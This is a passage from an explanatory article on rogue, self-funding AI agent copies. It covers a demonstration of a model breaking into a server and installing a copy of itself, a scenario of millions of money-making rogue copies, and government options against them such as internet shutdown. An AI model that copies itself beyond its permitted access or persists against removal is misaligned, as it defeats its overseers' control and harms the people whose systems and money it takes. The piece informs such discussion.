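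Self-funding copies could also be a nuisance without being catastrophic. *Personality self-replicators* compares them to computer viruses, which waste people's time and money and are hard to eradicate. Law-enforcement agencies from eight countries seized the servers behind the Emotet malware in 2021, and it was spreading again within a year. A commenter warns that incomplete crackdowns, like a half-finished course of antibiotics, could leave behind the agents that are hardest to remove.

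Governments would have more drastic options against a greater danger. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a global internet shutdown, high-altitude electromagnetic pulses that would disable electronics, and specialised AI that would hunt the rogue system. Segerie notes that shutting down the internet would disrupt food supplies to cities. No government would accept that damage to remove agents that sell logos and send spam, so a population of them might survive partly because it wasn't dangerous enough to justify such measures.

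Security researchers have shown that an AI model can break into a server and install a copy of itself there when people tell it to. O'Reilly, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Futurism, thought this was probably a first for AI but noted that malware has copied itself between machines for decades. O'Reilly knew of no case of anyone doing this with a language model outside a test.

In Anestrand's scenario, about 100,000 rogue copies were running by November 2026, 70% of them devoted to making money and many with start-up funds from people. The number reached a million in early 2027 and eventually leveled off at a few million. No such population is publicly known. At Sami's $30 a day per copy, 100,000 copies would spend $3 million a day, or about $1.1 billion a year. That is about 5% of the losses that victims of online crime reported to the FBI in 2025.
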